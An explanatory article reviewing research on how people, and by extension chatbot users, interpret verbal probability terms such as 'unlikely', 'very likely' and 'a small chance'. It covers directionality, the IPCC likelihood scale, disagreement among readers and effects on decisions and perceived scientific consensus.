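# How AI systems and their users understand "unlikely" and other words for small probabilities

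## What could it mean to understand "unlikely" less well than "likely"?

A verbal probability is a word or phrase for how probable something is, such as "likely", "unlikely", "a small chance" or "almost certain". Doctors, weather forecasters and intelligence analysts rely on them, and psychologists have spent more than half a century asking people what numbers they attach to each one. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now use them too, and mostly express uncertainty in words rather than percentages, as Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) point out in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*.

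Suppose an AI system writes that a medicine "is unlikely to cause harm." This is a low-likelihood hedge because it uses words to give an event, harm, a small probability. Readers differ on how small that probability is. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) reports that, averaged over several studies, human readers take "unlikely" to mean about 20% and "very unlikely" about 12%. If we take that average at face value, a typical reader would think the medicine has a one-in-five chance of causing harm, which may be far more than the writer meant. These figures vary considerably with context, so they are only a rough guide.

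Research on people suggests that readers handle "unlikely" worse than "likely". This can mean several things, depending on what counts as handling a word badly and which other sentence serves as the comparison.

"Likely" and "unlikely" differ in directionality as well as in the number they convey. Directionality is whether a verbal probability points to the event happening or not happening, whatever the number. "A small chance" is positive because it points to the event happening, and "unlikely" is negative.

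*Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) reviews the evidence for this idea, which Teigen introduced in 1988. One sign of a word's direction is the effect of adding "very", which raises the probability conveyed by "likely" but lowers the one conveyed by "unlikely". Another is the kind of reason people give when they finish a sentence such as "It is unlikely, because ...". A phrase can be negative without containing "not" or "un-", as in "the likelihood is low", an example from *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025). Phrases like "a small chance" are harder to classify because "chance" points toward the event and "small" points away from it, and Teigen notes that readers sometimes take such phrases in either direction.

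Directionality also doesn't depend on whether the news is good. "A high risk of death" is directionally positive but bad news, while "unlikely to cause harm" is directionally negative but reassuring.

### Doubt about the event and doubt about the answer

The sentence "I'm not sure, but this is unlikely to cause harm" contains two hedges. "Unlikely" describes how probable the harm is, while "I'm not sure" is an answer-confidence hedge, a statement of doubt about the system's own answer.

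The size of a probability and how sure someone is of it can vary separately. Suppose good trials show that a drug harms one patient in fifty. A system with access to the trial results can be quite sure that the probability of harm is small. The system might also guess that a second, untested drug is unlikely to cause harm, but it should be unsure of that guess. Dropping "I'm not sure" would misrepresent the evidence about the untested drug, even if 2% turned out to be the right figure for both drugs.

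Everyday language only loosely separates a speaker's uncertainty from uncertainty in the world. Teigen contrasts "I am uncertain" with "it is uncertain", and cites work by Ülkümen and colleagues on two volumes of the *New York Times*. Writers tended to use "likely", "chance" and "probability" with numbers and outside evidence, and "sure", "confident" and "certain" for subjective judgments. But many words serve both purposes. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how language models put uncertainty into words, has a single category for "think", "believe", "might" and "probably". A chatbot that writes "this is probably safe" could be reporting a frequency or making a guess.

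The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, has a formal rule separating confidence from likelihood. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) provides one set of terms for confidence in a finding, from "very low" to "very high", and another for the likelihood of an outcome. Under this guidance, confidence depends on the quality and agreement of the evidence and should not be read as a probability.

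The distinction separates two lines of research on language models: how well a model's stated confidence tracks its accuracy, and what numbers it attaches to probability words. Petridis and colleagues study the second. A model could consistently interpret "unlikely" as 20% and still be very bad at judging which things are unlikely.

### Three candidates for the positive version

To show that readers do worse with "unlikely", a researcher has to compare it with a positive expression. At least three rewrites of the opening sentence could count as its positive equivalent.

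| Version | Sentence | Probability of harm | Points toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | This is unlikely to cause harm. | small | no harm |
| Mirror term | This is likely to cause harm. | large | harm |
| Same-level positive phrase | There is a small chance that this will cause harm. | small | harm |
| Complementary statement | This is likely to be harmless. | small | no harm |

The mirror term is the opposite word at about the same distance from 50%. Writers can't use it as a substitute because it would reverse the forecast, but it is useful for measurement. In *Never Say "Not"*, Smithson, Budescu and colleagues (2011) compared people's readings of "very likely" and "very unlikely" in sentences from an IPCC report. They subtracted the answers for "very unlikely" from 100%, so the two sets of answers should look alike if readers treat the words as exact opposites.

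In the mirror comparison, the direction of the wording and the level of probability change together. If readers do worse with "very unlikely", the cause might be the negative wording, or people might find small probabilities harder to think about than large ones. Some of the negative sentences that Smithson and colleagues used also described a negative event, for example that heat waves would *not* continue to become more frequent. The researchers saw signs that these double negatives had confused some readers, and they proposed a cleaner design that pairs each of the two probability words with both an event and its opposite. For the opening sentence, this design would need "likely to cause harm", "unlikely to cause harm", "likely to be harmless" and the rather awkward "unlikely to be harmless".

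A same-level positive phrase conveys roughly the same probability as the original phrase but changes the direction. Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota (2020), in *Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust*, paired "unlikely" with "a small probability", "a small likelihood" and "a small chance", and "very unlikely" with the same phrases plus "very". Comparing the phrases in each pair can isolate the effect of direction, provided that readers attach about the same number to both. Researchers have to check this each time.

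The complementary statement expresses the same forecast in terms of the opposite event. The two probabilities must add up to 100%, so if the probability of harm is 10%, the probability of no harm is 90%. Writers could use this statement to avoid "unlikely", but Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota objected that it still focuses the reader's attention on the event not happening, as "unlikely" does.

A later experiment supports them. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues showed each of 802 people in the UK one of four versions of a forecast about global warming reaching 3 °C. "A small probability" drew attention to the possibility that it would happen. "Unlikely" drew attention to the possibility that it would not, and so did "likely" when applied to warming *not* reaching 3 °C. People also inferred more agreement among scientists from "a small probability" than from either of those wordings. So the two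 alternatives to "unlikely" affected readers differently, though both are positive in some sense and faithful to the forecast.

A study that uses one comparison therefore does not settle the others. Even if readers disagree more about "very unlikely" than about "very likely", they might disagree just as much about "a very small chance" as about "very unlikely".

### An official dictionary

Some organisations have tried to settle by decree what these words mean. The IPCC's list, from the 2010 guidance note, is the one that psychologists have studied most closely:

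| Positive term | Probability | Negative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 66% or more | Unlikely | 33% or less |
| Very likely | 90% or more | Very unlikely | 10% or less |
| Virtually certain | 99% or more | Exceptionally unlikely | 1% or less |

A middle term, "about as likely as not", covers 33% to 66%, and the note describes the boundaries as "fuzzy". The scale is still in use. Lee, Calvin and colleagues (2023) repeat it in the *Synthesis Report of the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report (AR6)*, and the IPCC's *Background material* (2026) for a workshop on assessment methods refers to the 2010 note.

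The ranges are nested, so an outcome with a probability of 0.5% is exceptionally unlikely, very unlikely and unlikely all at once. Under the IPCC's definition, "unlikely to cause harm" describes a product that harms 5 users in 1,000 as well as one that harms 300 in 1,000.

The scale also has only negative terms for probabilities below 33% and only positive terms for those above 66%, so someone who sticks to the list has no positive phrase for a small probability. This is why people working with IPCC reports so naturally make the mirror comparison, and why those reports alone can't be used to separate the effect of a negative word from the effect of a small number.

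Other official dictionaries define "unlikely" differently. In Teigen's comparison, it covers 10–33% for the European Food Safety Authority and 10–40% for NATO. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) gives 20–45% for the US National Intelligence Council and 15–20% for Britain's Defence Intelligence. The IPCC would call a probability of 12% "unlikely", while the American council would call it "very unlikely". The British list has no word for 12%, because it falls in a gap between two categories.

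Publishing a table of what these phrases mean also does little to change how readers interpret them. When British and Australian readers studied by Ho and colleagues read IPCC sentences with the IPCC's table available, only about a quarter of their best estimates fell inside the official ranges. People also tend to assume that everyone else reads these phrases as they do, which gives them little reason to consult a table. People reading a chatbot's answer usually don't have one.

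### Spread, bias and incoherence

Readers could misunderstand "unlikely" in three ways. They could disagree with one another about what number it means, they could agree on the wrong number, or they could give numbers for different words that are inconsistent with each other. The figures in the examples below are invented.

Spread is how much readers disagree about what a word means. Suppose five people read "unlikely" as 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 35%, and "likely" as 76%, 78%, 80%, 82% and 84%. The averages, 20% and 80%, are equally far from 50%. But a writer who assumes the average will be within 4 points of any one reader's interpretation of "likely", and could be off by 15 points for "unlikely". Real readers can disagree even more, with some taking "unlikely" to mean 5% and others 50%. The equivalent for a language model is how much its answers vary when it is asked the same question many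 times.

Bias is the gap between the number the writer meant and the number readers as a group take away. If the writer means 5% and five readers answer 18%, 19%, 20%, 21% and 22%, the readers agree closely, but on average they put the risk at four times what the writer meant. Estimates like these, which are closer to 50% than the writer meant, are called regressive. To measure bias, a researcher has to know what the writer meant, and an official scale can provide that number. It is much less clear what could provide it for a chatbot's sentence.

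Spread and bias get tangled together in practice, because readers whose average sits near 0% have little room to disagree on one side. Smithson and colleagues deal with this by using a measure called precision, written φ, which is high when readers agree. In their model the variance of the answers is

σ² = μ(1 − μ) / (φ + 1),

where μ is the average answer as a fraction of one. Keep precision fixed at 15 and move the average from 5% to 25%, and the standard deviation, a common measure of spread, doubles from about 5 percentage points to about 11. Nothing about the readers' agreement has changed except where on the scale it sits. A researcher who finds more spread for "very unlikely" therefore has to ask whether regressive estimates produced it, or whether precision really is lower.

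A reader's answers are incoherent when the numbers given to different words don't fit together. Suppose a reader gives "unlikely" 15% and "likely" 70%. If the words were exact complements, the numbers would add up to 100, but they add up to 85. Petridis and colleagues measure this with the complementarity gap, which is the average number given to a word plus the average number given to its mirror term, minus 100. For this reader, the gap is 15 + 70 − 100 = −15.

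The measure combines the answers for both words, so it cannot show which word is responsible for a gap, as Petridis and colleagues acknowledge. Averaging across readers can also hide gaps. If one reader answers 30 and 80 and another answers 10 and 80, their gaps are +10 and −10, and the group's average gap is zero.

A gap may not be a mistake, since no rule of English makes "likely" and "unlikely" exact complements. Someone could sensibly use "unlikely" for probabilities around 15%, "likely" for those around 70%, and other words for those in between.

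That same reader would put a medicine's risk of harm at 15% if told it is "unlikely to cause harm", but at 30% if told it is "likely to be harmless", because the reader takes "likely" to mean a 70% chance. Under the IPCC's guidance, the two forms go together, since calling an outcome "likely" implies that every alternative is "unlikely". A writer who switches from the first form to the second for style would double this reader's estimate of the risk without meaning to.

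## What does "unlikely" tell a reader besides a number?

Suppose forecaster A says it is possible that the price of oil will reach $20 in October, and forecaster B says this is not quite certain. In the prize lecture *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, Teigen (2025) recalls asking one group which forecaster had the higher probability in mind. About two-thirds chose B. When Teigen told a second group that the price did reach $20 and asked who had been more right, about two-thirds chose A.

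If people judged forecasts only by their numbers, B should have won both times, because B gave a higher probability to an event that happened. Teigen's explanation is that A's positive phrase put A "on the right track". B had drawn attention to the chance that the price would fall short, which did not happen.

The result also holds for positive and negative phrases that people take to convey the same probability. In *Verbal probabilities* (Teigen and Brun, 2003), people rated the positive phrase as more correct than the negative one if the event occurred.

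In a similar experiment, Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, asked people to imagine a financial adviser who says that a stock is "unlikely" to rise substantially, or that it has "about a 20% chance" of doing so, and an investor who then doesn't buy the stock. People found the adviser more credible with the number if the stock rose, and more credible with "unlikely" if it didn't. A second, larger experiment with a 25% chance found the same pattern. For high probabilities, where "likely" and "a 70% chance" both suggest that the event will happen, the choice between words and numbers made no difference.

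People in the second experiment said that "unlikely" meant 48% on average, which is so far above other estimates that some of them may have misunderstood the question. But this can't explain why, when the stock rose, they rated an adviser who said "unlikely" as less credible than one who said 25%, because an adviser who meant 48% would have been less wrong.

### Finishing the sentence

In the 1990s Teigen and Wibecke Brun devised what Teigen calls an "acid test" of a phrase's direction, in which people finish a sentence by giving a reason. After "It is possible that oil prices will go up, because", people write something like "demand is growing". After "It is not quite certain", they write that new oil fields are opening. People mostly agree about a phrase's direction even when they disagree about what number it means.

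Juanchich and colleagues used a version of this test in their 2025 study of climate forecasts. They ran eight experiments with 4,150 participants and preregistered all of them, recording their plans before collecting the data. In the first, 301 people in the UK read that a flood was "unlikely", or one of three other phrases, and chose between two reasons, that the area is close to the river or that it is far from it. Participants also gave a numerical probability for one of the phrases.

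In another task, participants looked at an IPCC graph of projected sea-level rise and picked an amount to complete a sentence such as "It is unlikely that the sea level will rise by ... metres." The researchers classed amounts outside the graph's uncertainty bands as out of range.

| Phrase | Average probability | Chose a reason against the flood | Chose an out-of-range sea-level rise |
|---|---|---|---|
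| Unlikely | 19% | 91% | 61% |
| The likelihood is low | 18% | 86% | 40% |
| A small probability | 15% | 43% | 21% |
| A small possibility | 15% | 21% | 23% |

The averages in the second column are close enough that the differences could be due to chance, but the reasons differ far more. In a second experiment, with 481 people, 97% gave a reason against the flood after "unlikely", compared with 20% after "a small possibility". People took "unlikely" to mean a slightly higher probability (24% versus 19%), so the difference in reasons didn't arise because they thought the flood was less probable.

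Readers split almost evenly over "a small probability", so it is a rather weak example of a positive phrase. Studies that use it as the alternative to "unlikely" may therefore understate the effect of a clearly positive phrase.

### Picturing an unlikely outcome

The last column of the table is odd because people who translate "unlikely" as about 19% also use it for amounts of sea-level rise that are barely possible according to the graph. The mismatch was clearer in the second experiment, which replaced the IPCC graph with a bar chart of results from 200 climate models, all between 50 and 90 centimetres. When completing the "unlikely" sentence, 60% of people chose an amount that none of the models had produced, compared with 11% for "a small possibility".

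Misreading the chart doesn't explain these choices. The 86% of participants who correctly answered three questions about how many models showed a given rise chose the extreme values as often as everyone else.

People also use other probability words in strange ways when they have to supply the outcome. In *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*, Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon (2013) showed people charts of how long laptop batteries had lasted, how much weight dieters had lost and how much jeans had shrunk. Around three-quarters of them completed "it is possible" sentences with the highest value on the chart, although such extremes were rare and people usually translate "possible" as about 50%. So positive phrases can also lead people to choose extreme values, but ones that have actually occurred.

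People seem to call an outcome likely when it is typical and unlikely when it is far from typical, without adding up the probabilities. Teigen describes a study of forecast highway costs in which 79% of participants called a cost between $100 million and $110 million likely. This range was in the middle of the distribution and had a probability of only 16%. The high and low ends each had the same probability, but few participants called them likely.

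Teigen concludes that official dictionaries of probability words, such as the IPCC's, are valid only for events that either happen or don't. "Unlikely to cause harm" can describe such an event. But suppose a chatbot writes that a drug is "unlikely to raise your blood pressure by more than 10 points" because one patient in five had a rise that large. If readers treat blood pressure as they treat sea level, many will picture a rise that no patient in the trial had.

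### Direction and decisions

The best-known evidence that direction affects decisions comes from Teigen and Brun (1999), in *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions*. They described Marianne, a migraine patient considering a new and controversial treatment. They told some participants that there was "some possibility" it would help, and others that it was "quite uncertain" it would help. They assumed that both phrases meant a probability of roughly 30–35%.

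*How Do Speakers Choose Uncertainty Phrases to Express Guilt Probabilities?* (Juanchich and Villejoubert, 2009) gives figures for three groups deciding whether to recommend a treatment. In the group given a positive phrase, 90% recommended it, compared with 32% of those given a negative phrase and 58% of those given only a number.

Direction may not account for all of this large difference. "Quite uncertain" can also mean that nobody has studied the treatment properly, which is a good reason to avoid a controversial therapy. "Unlikely" is less open to that reading, so the figures for Marianne may overstate the effect of replacing "unlikely" with "a small chance".

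The effect also seems to shrink when people can learn from their mistakes. In *Effect of the directionality of verbal probabilities in a shoot/don't shoot task*, Juanchich, Gourdon-Kanhukamwe and colleagues (2019) gave people forecasts of whether a suspect had a gun, then one second to decide whether to shoot. Each person made 64 decisions. In two experiments, people saw the consequences of each decision, and direction shifted their choices by 4% and 3%. In a third experiment, without this feedback, the shift was 13%. The samples were small (87, 75 and 55 people), so the comparison is only suggestive. Few people who read that a medicine is unlikely to harm them will get this much practice with such forecasts.

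Collins and Mandel asked more directly whether a forecast sounds like advice. People thought that an adviser who said "unlikely" had communicated a recommendation more clearly than a probability, and they thought the reverse for "a 25% chance". It is harder to tell which of the two forecasts communicated a recommendation more clearly, because Collins and Mandel give the number the higher rating in their results section but later describe it as the less clear of the two. The first finding is therefore safer to rely on.

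Terum (2006), in *Interpretations and assessments of verbal probability expressions*, a master's thesis at the University of Oslo, found that direction had less influence. People treated these phrases more as statements about probability than as pointers toward or away from an event, though they didn't ignore the direction. Teigen, who helped develop the idea that direction matters, supervised the thesis.

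It is also compatible with the other findings. When Teigen asked which oil forecaster had the higher probability in mind, most people picked the one who used the negative phrase, so they could still infer the number despite the phrase's direction. The experiments on Marianne and on sea-level rise varied the direction while holding the number roughly constant, so they show that direction matters when two phrases convey similar probabilities. They can't show whether direction would outweigh a large difference in probability, such as that between "unlikely" and "likely", and Terum's result suggests that it usually wouldn't.

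### Is direction just part of the number?

One group of psychologists thinks a phrase's direction may follow from the probabilities it covers. Their argument uses a membership function m(p), which records how well a phrase describes each probability p, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). For "unlikely", someone might set m(0.1) at 1, m(0.3) at 0.6 and m(0.7) at 0.

Budescu, Karelitz and Wallsten (2003), in *Predicting the directionality of probability words from their membership functions*, asked people to judge how well phrases described eleven probabilities, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and to complete sentences containing the same phrases. The membership functions drawn from these judgments predicted which kind of reason people would give in their sentences, and did so across contexts. According to Juanchich and Villejoubert, the predictions were correct 85% of the time and used only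 where a function peaked and which way it was skewed. On this account, because "unlikely" describes low probabilities, it directs attention to the event not happening.

Two phrases can have the same average but differently shaped functions, so "a small possibility" may not be a counterexample, even though it describes equally low probabilities and points toward the event. Perhaps the range of "unlikely" extends to zero while that of "a small possibility" ends just above it, which would also fit the sea-level answers. In 2025, Juanchich and colleagues asked for a single number rather than a whole function, so their results don't rule this out.

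Evidence from speakers also favours the link with probability. Juanchich and Villejoubert asked French students to play a criminal profiler. A computer program put the probability of a suspect's guilt at 20% or 80%, and the students had to report this to a police officer in words. All the students given 20% used negative phrases, and all those given 80% used positive ones.

Nobody chose a positive phrase for 20%. The researchers suggest that the students may have been reluctant to point toward the guilt of someone who was probably innocent, or that the computer's number may have put them in a calculating frame of mind. The setting had some effect, because the students' phrases for 20% pointed less strongly toward innocence when they also read about the suspect's background.

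### What the speaker is comparing with

Whether people describe a small probability with a negative phrase, such as "unlikely", or a positive one, such as "a chance", depends partly on what they are comparing it with, so a listener can infer more than a number from the phrase. In an earlier experiment that Juanchich and colleagues describe, people more often called a 30% probability "unlikely" when it followed an estimate of 50%, and "a chance" when it followed an estimate of 10%. Speakers use negative phrases to correct an estimate downward and positive phrases to correct one upward.

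The comparison can also come from the surrounding words. Teigen and Brun found in 2003 that people preferred positive phrases when the text gave the number of students a course would admit, and negative phrases when it gave the number the course would reject.

This account and the membership-function account can both be right. The probability may determine the direction in most cases, and the reference point may determine it when the speaker could reasonably choose either direction, as at 30%. If so, "this is unlikely to cause harm" gives the reader a small probability and a hint that somebody thought the risk was higher.

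### Why "unlikely" sounds like disagreement

When people often use a phrase to correct others, it may suggest that the speaker disagrees with someone. Juanchich and colleagues tested this in 2025 by asking people to imagine a television discussion in which one climate scientist says that a 3 °C temperature rise is "unlikely", or that there is "a small possibility" of it. In their second experiment, 48% of people thought the scientist who said "unlikely" disagreed with the others, compared with 22% for "a small possibility". People who had chosen a sea-level rise that looked impossible also saw disagreement more often (46% against 30%).

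Televised discussions tend to involve argument, so the third experiment used newspaper headlines instead. Its 414 participants estimated how many out of 100 climate scientists would agree with each forecast and judged how far it was based on objective evidence. For a forecast of warming in Australia, both ratings were much lower with "unlikely" than with "a small possibility". The gap in perceived agreement was more than one standard deviation, which is very large for a change of a few words. For a forecast of declining rainfall in Africa, the gap in perceived agreement was about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the gap in perceived evidence was too small to distinguish from chance.

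The fifth experiment was the one with four forecasts of global warming reaching 3 °C, all attributed to the IPCC. These are its results in full:

| Wording | Scientists out of 100 thought to agree | Thought it drew attention to warming reaching 3 °C | Concern about climate change (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely to reach 3 °C | 42 | 34% | 2.64 |
| A small probability of reaching 3 °C | 59 | 75% | 2.66 |
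| A 10–33% probability of reaching 3 °C | 62 | 79% | 2.80 |
| Likely not to reach 3 °C | 40 | 39% | 2.70 |

The numerical forecast had a similar effect to the positive phrase. This may be because a percentage needs a noun such as "probability", and "a 10–33% probability of" something names what might happen.

The fourth experiment, with 497 people, compared the forecast that warming was "unlikely" to be more than 2 °C with the forecast that it was "likely" to be less than 2 °C. The "likely" wording raised perceived agreement, which "likely not" had not done in the other experiment. Juanchich and colleagues suspect that the word "not" made the difference, but the two experiments also used different amounts of warming and different emissions scenarios. We can't tell from either experiment how people would respond to "likely to be harmless", which has no "not" but still denies the harm.

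The researchers hadn't expected the null result in the last column. Wording changed what people thought the forecast drew attention to, but it didn't measurably change how worried they were. One participant commented that the negative version could itself be alarming because it seemed to deny how serious the problem was.

In the sixth experiment, the researchers therefore asked 873 people how much concern the forecast was *meant* to cause. This time, "a small probability" scored higher than "unlikely" for both temperature and winter rainfall. Together, the two experiments suggest that readers recognise "unlikely" as an attempt to play something down but don't necessarily feel less concerned.

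The sixth experiment also shows that the effect on perceived scientific agreement depends on what readers already believe. When the forecast was for UK warming of more than 2.3 °C, people inferred less agreement from "unlikely" than from "a small probability". When it was for more than 4.1 °C, there was no clear difference. Most people expected warming to exceed 2.3 °C, so they may have thought that a scientist who called this unlikely was wrong and that most other scientists would disagree.

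If that is right, part of the apparent effect of "unlikely" on perceived consensus comes from readers' own disagreement with the forecast. The word still matters, because readers are more inclined to treat "unlikely" as a claim against the event than "a small probability". But the large effect for Australian warming is a poor guide to how people would react to a forecast about an unfamiliar medicine.

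### Hearing "unlikely" twice

Mislavsky and Gaertig found in 2021 that when two advisers both called a rise in a stock "rather likely", many listeners concluded that it was more likely than that. When both advisers called it "rather unlikely", many concluded that it was less likely than that. The researchers thought this happened because "rather likely" conveys a probability above 50% and "rather unlikely" conveys one below it.

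In *Combining verbal forecasts* (2022), Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre suspected that direction was responsible and added two phrases to separate the explanations. The positive phrase "a chance" conveyed a probability of about 42%, lower than the roughly 52% conveyed by the negative phrase "not completely certain". In their first study, 597 people heard one analyst's forecast and rated how likely the stock was to rise, from 1 (nearly impossible) to 10 (nearly certain). They rated it again after hearing a second analyst make the same forecast.

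| Both analysts' forecast | Rating after one analyst | Rating after two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rather unlikely | 4.15 | 3.49 | −0.66 |
| Not completely certain | 5.49 | 4.97 | −0.52 |
| A chance | 5.91 | 6.77 | +0.86 |
| Rather likely | 7.03 | 8.04 | +1.01 |
| 30–40% | 4.77 | 5.32 | +0.55 |
| 60–70% | 6.71 | 7.21 | +0.50 |

The ratings moved in the direction of the phrase, whichever side of 50% it was on, which Teigen and colleagues call the reinforcement effect. Even a repeated forecast of 30–40% raised the rating, another sign that people treat percentages as pointing toward the event.

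Whether listeners are making a mistake depends on the probability they started with. Suppose two analysts have separate evidence, and each concludes from it that a stock has a 30% chance of rising. If everyone had previously put the chance at 10%, each analyst's evidence multiplied the odds by about 3.9, from 1:9 to 3:7. Someone combining the evidence should multiply the odds by 3.9 twice, which gives a probability of about 62%. If everyone had started at 50%, each piece of evidence reduced the odds from 1:1 to 3:7, and both together reduce the probability to about 16%.

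So two forecasts of 30% can be good reason to raise an estimate or to lower it, depending on the starting point. This example uses the starting points from the experiment on reference points, where people preferred "a chance" after 10% and "unlikely" after 50%. A listener who takes "a chance" as an upward correction and "unlikely" as a downward one would be right to let the second forecast reinforce the first, as long as the analysts had separate evidence. If both analysts had read the same report, the estimate should stay at 30%. Two chatbots trained on much the same text are probably closer to this case.

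The effect also appeared when the two forecasts differed. Teigen and colleagues had some people judge "rather unlikely" and "not completely certain" separately, and their estimates averaged 40%. Other people, who heard both phrases applied to the same stock, put its chances at 33%. For "a chance" and "rather likely", the separate estimates averaged 50% and the combined estimate was 54%.

These shifts are modest, and many people don't make them. In a final study, participants described the combined forecast by repeating the analysts' phrase or choosing a stronger or weaker one. After two forecasts of "a chance", 64% repeated the phrase, 28% moved up to "a fair chance" and 8% moved down to "a small chance". After two forecasts of "not certain", 88% repeated the phrase.

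Teigen and colleagues also didn't test a positive phrase that conveys a probability as low as "unlikely" does. In their first study, "a chance" meant about 42% and "rather unlikely" about 27%. If the effect depends on direction, two forecasts of "a small chance of harm" should make harm seem more probable than one does, but "small" might weaken or cancel the effect.

Direction can also distort how people judge two events together. Teigen reports that people sometimes think two "likely" events are more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all, which cannot be true. When both events are "uncertain", people judge the combination to be even more uncertain, so the negative wording leads them to the right answer.

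## Do people agree less about "unlikely" than about "likely"?

People usually agree less about "unlikely" than about "likely", but the size of the difference varies a lot between studies. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) provides the best-known evidence, although its experiment was designed to test whether ordinary readers understand the IPCC's probability words as the IPCC defines them. The researchers recruited 223 people around the University of Illinois, about 60% of them students, and gave each person 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. "Very likely", "likely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" appeared in three sentences each, and the remaining sentence used "more likely than not".

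For each sentence, readers used a slider to give their best estimate of the probability that the report's authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values the authors could have meant. One group got no help, and a second could click a button to open the IPCC's table of definitions. A third saw the official range next to the word in every sentence, and a fourth saw a narrower range within the official one, 5 or 10 percentage points wide.

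Readers tended to give numbers closer to 50% than the IPCC's definitions, especially for the more extreme words. Among those who got no help, about half gave a range for "very unlikely" that lay entirely outside the IPCC's, compared with about a third for "very likely". The share was 18.5% for both "unlikely" and "likely".

Budescu and colleagues didn't compare positive words with negative ones. Smithson noticed in their graphs that the answers for the negative words looked more scattered, and reanalysed the data with them. These are the average best estimates for the "very" pair that Smithson and colleagues reported in 2011:

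| Help given to readers | "Very likely" | "Very unlikely" | 100% minus "very unlikely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9% | 34.8% | 65.2% |
| Table available | 81.6% | 31.4% | 68.6% |
| Official range in the sentence | 82.8% | 29.8% | 70.2% |
| Narrower range in the sentence | 85.6% | 22.5% | 77.5% |

If the phrases were exact opposites, the second and last columns would match. On average, readers without help took "very unlikely" to mean a probability above 30%, while the IPCC's maximum is 10%.

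These averages are a little misleading. In a blog post about the reanalysis, *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part II*, Smithson explains that the medians for the two phrases were fairly similar once the negative answers were reversed. The averages differ because the answers for "very unlikely" have a longer tail. In three of the four groups, about a quarter of readers thought that "very unlikely" could mean a probability above 80%. Probably few of them had understood the sentence.

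### Separating disagreement from the average

The extra spread for "very unlikely" could just be a by-product of its less extreme average, so Smithson and colleagues looked at precision, which allows for this. They used a method called beta regression, which treats the answers as following a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on the average, μ, and the precision, φ. Ordinary regression has one equation, for the average. Beta regression has two, and estimates them together:

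log(μ / (1 − μ)) = a sum of effects on the average

log φ = a sum of effects on the precision

The wording of the phrase appears in both equations, and Smithson and colleagues found that it mattered in both. If "very unlikely" only pulled the average toward 50%, the wording would matter only in the first.

The published coefficients imply a precision of about 4.5 for "very likely" and 2.3 for "very unlikely" in the best estimates of readers who got no help, after allowing for some people generally giving more extreme answers than others. At the averages the model predicts, these correspond to standard deviations of about 18 and 27 percentage points. If the average had shifted but the precision had stayed at 4.5, the standard deviation for "very unlikely" would have been about 21 points. So the shift in the average explains about a third of the extra spread, and lower precision explains the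 rest.

Putting numbers in the sentences increased agreement among readers more for "very likely" than for "very unlikely". By the same calculation, the narrower range roughly tripled the precision of the best estimates for "very likely" and raised it by about 60% for "very unlikely". Making the table available lowered the precision for "very unlikely" by about a sixth, perhaps because some readers consulted it and others didn't.

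### The trouble with the sentences

Smithson and colleagues couldn't rule out that double negatives, such as the one in the sentence about heat waves, caused much of the difference. The IPCC report contained too few negative phrases for the experiment, so Budescu and colleagues changed "likely" or "very likely" to "unlikely" or "very unlikely" in four sentences, including that one. Of the 63 probability phrases that Smithson counted in the report, 36 were "likely" and none were plain "unlikely", so all three of the experiment's "unlikely" sentences are altered. Two of them say it is unlikely that something has not happened or will not happen, and the third is about "factors other than" human influence.

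Double negatives are less of a problem in the sentences with "very unlikely", since only the one about heat waves has one. Another says that a large, abrupt change in a system of ocean currents is very unlikely this century. The 2011 analysis used only "very likely" and "very unlikely", so it is less vulnerable to this problem than the longer version that Smithson and colleagues published in 2012, which added "likely" and "unlikely" and found the same pattern.

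Two findings give reason to doubt that double negatives explain everything. Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same phrase, although they compared the numbers people gave, not how much people disagreed. The 2012 paper also reports a similar pattern when the same readers put numbers on the phrases alone. A double negative can't confuse someone who sees only the word "unlikely", unless the confusion carries over from an earlier task.

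Smithson and colleagues proposed a design that would distinguish three possible causes of the disagreement by pairing each word with an event and its opposite. If the word "unlikely" is the cause, both sentences that contain it should produce more disagreement than the two with "likely". If negative events are the cause, both sentences about the event not happening should produce more disagreement than the other two. If double negatives are the cause, only "unlikely that it won't happen" should produce more disagreement than the rest.

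### Does the difference appear elsewhere?

*Verbal probabilities: Very likely to be somewhat more confusing than numbers* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) found the same difference in spread in a larger experiment, which used sentences from US intelligence reports. The experiment mainly compared ways of showing readers the official definitions, but the paper also looked at each phrase separately. The 924 participants were members of the public, just over half of them in Australia. The standard deviations of their best estimates were about 21 points for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and 13 for both "likely" and "very likely".

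This time the averages can't explain the difference in agreement, because participants put "unlikely" at 29% and "likely" at 73%, which are almost equally far from 50%. The sentences used might explain it, because each phrase appeared in only two of them and no sentence appeared with both a phrase and its opposite.

Surveys that present the phrases without sentences avoid that problem. For *Perception of Probability Words*, Fagen-Ulmschneider (2019) asked contacts on social media to put numbers on 17 phrases and got 123 responses, mostly from undergraduates. The middle half of the answers ran from 65% to 75% for "likely" and from 10% to 30% for "unlikely". In *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability*, Sileo and Moens (2022) used the survey as a standard for testing language models and listed its medians as 70 ± 11.3 for "likely" and 20 ± 15.0 for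 "unlikely".

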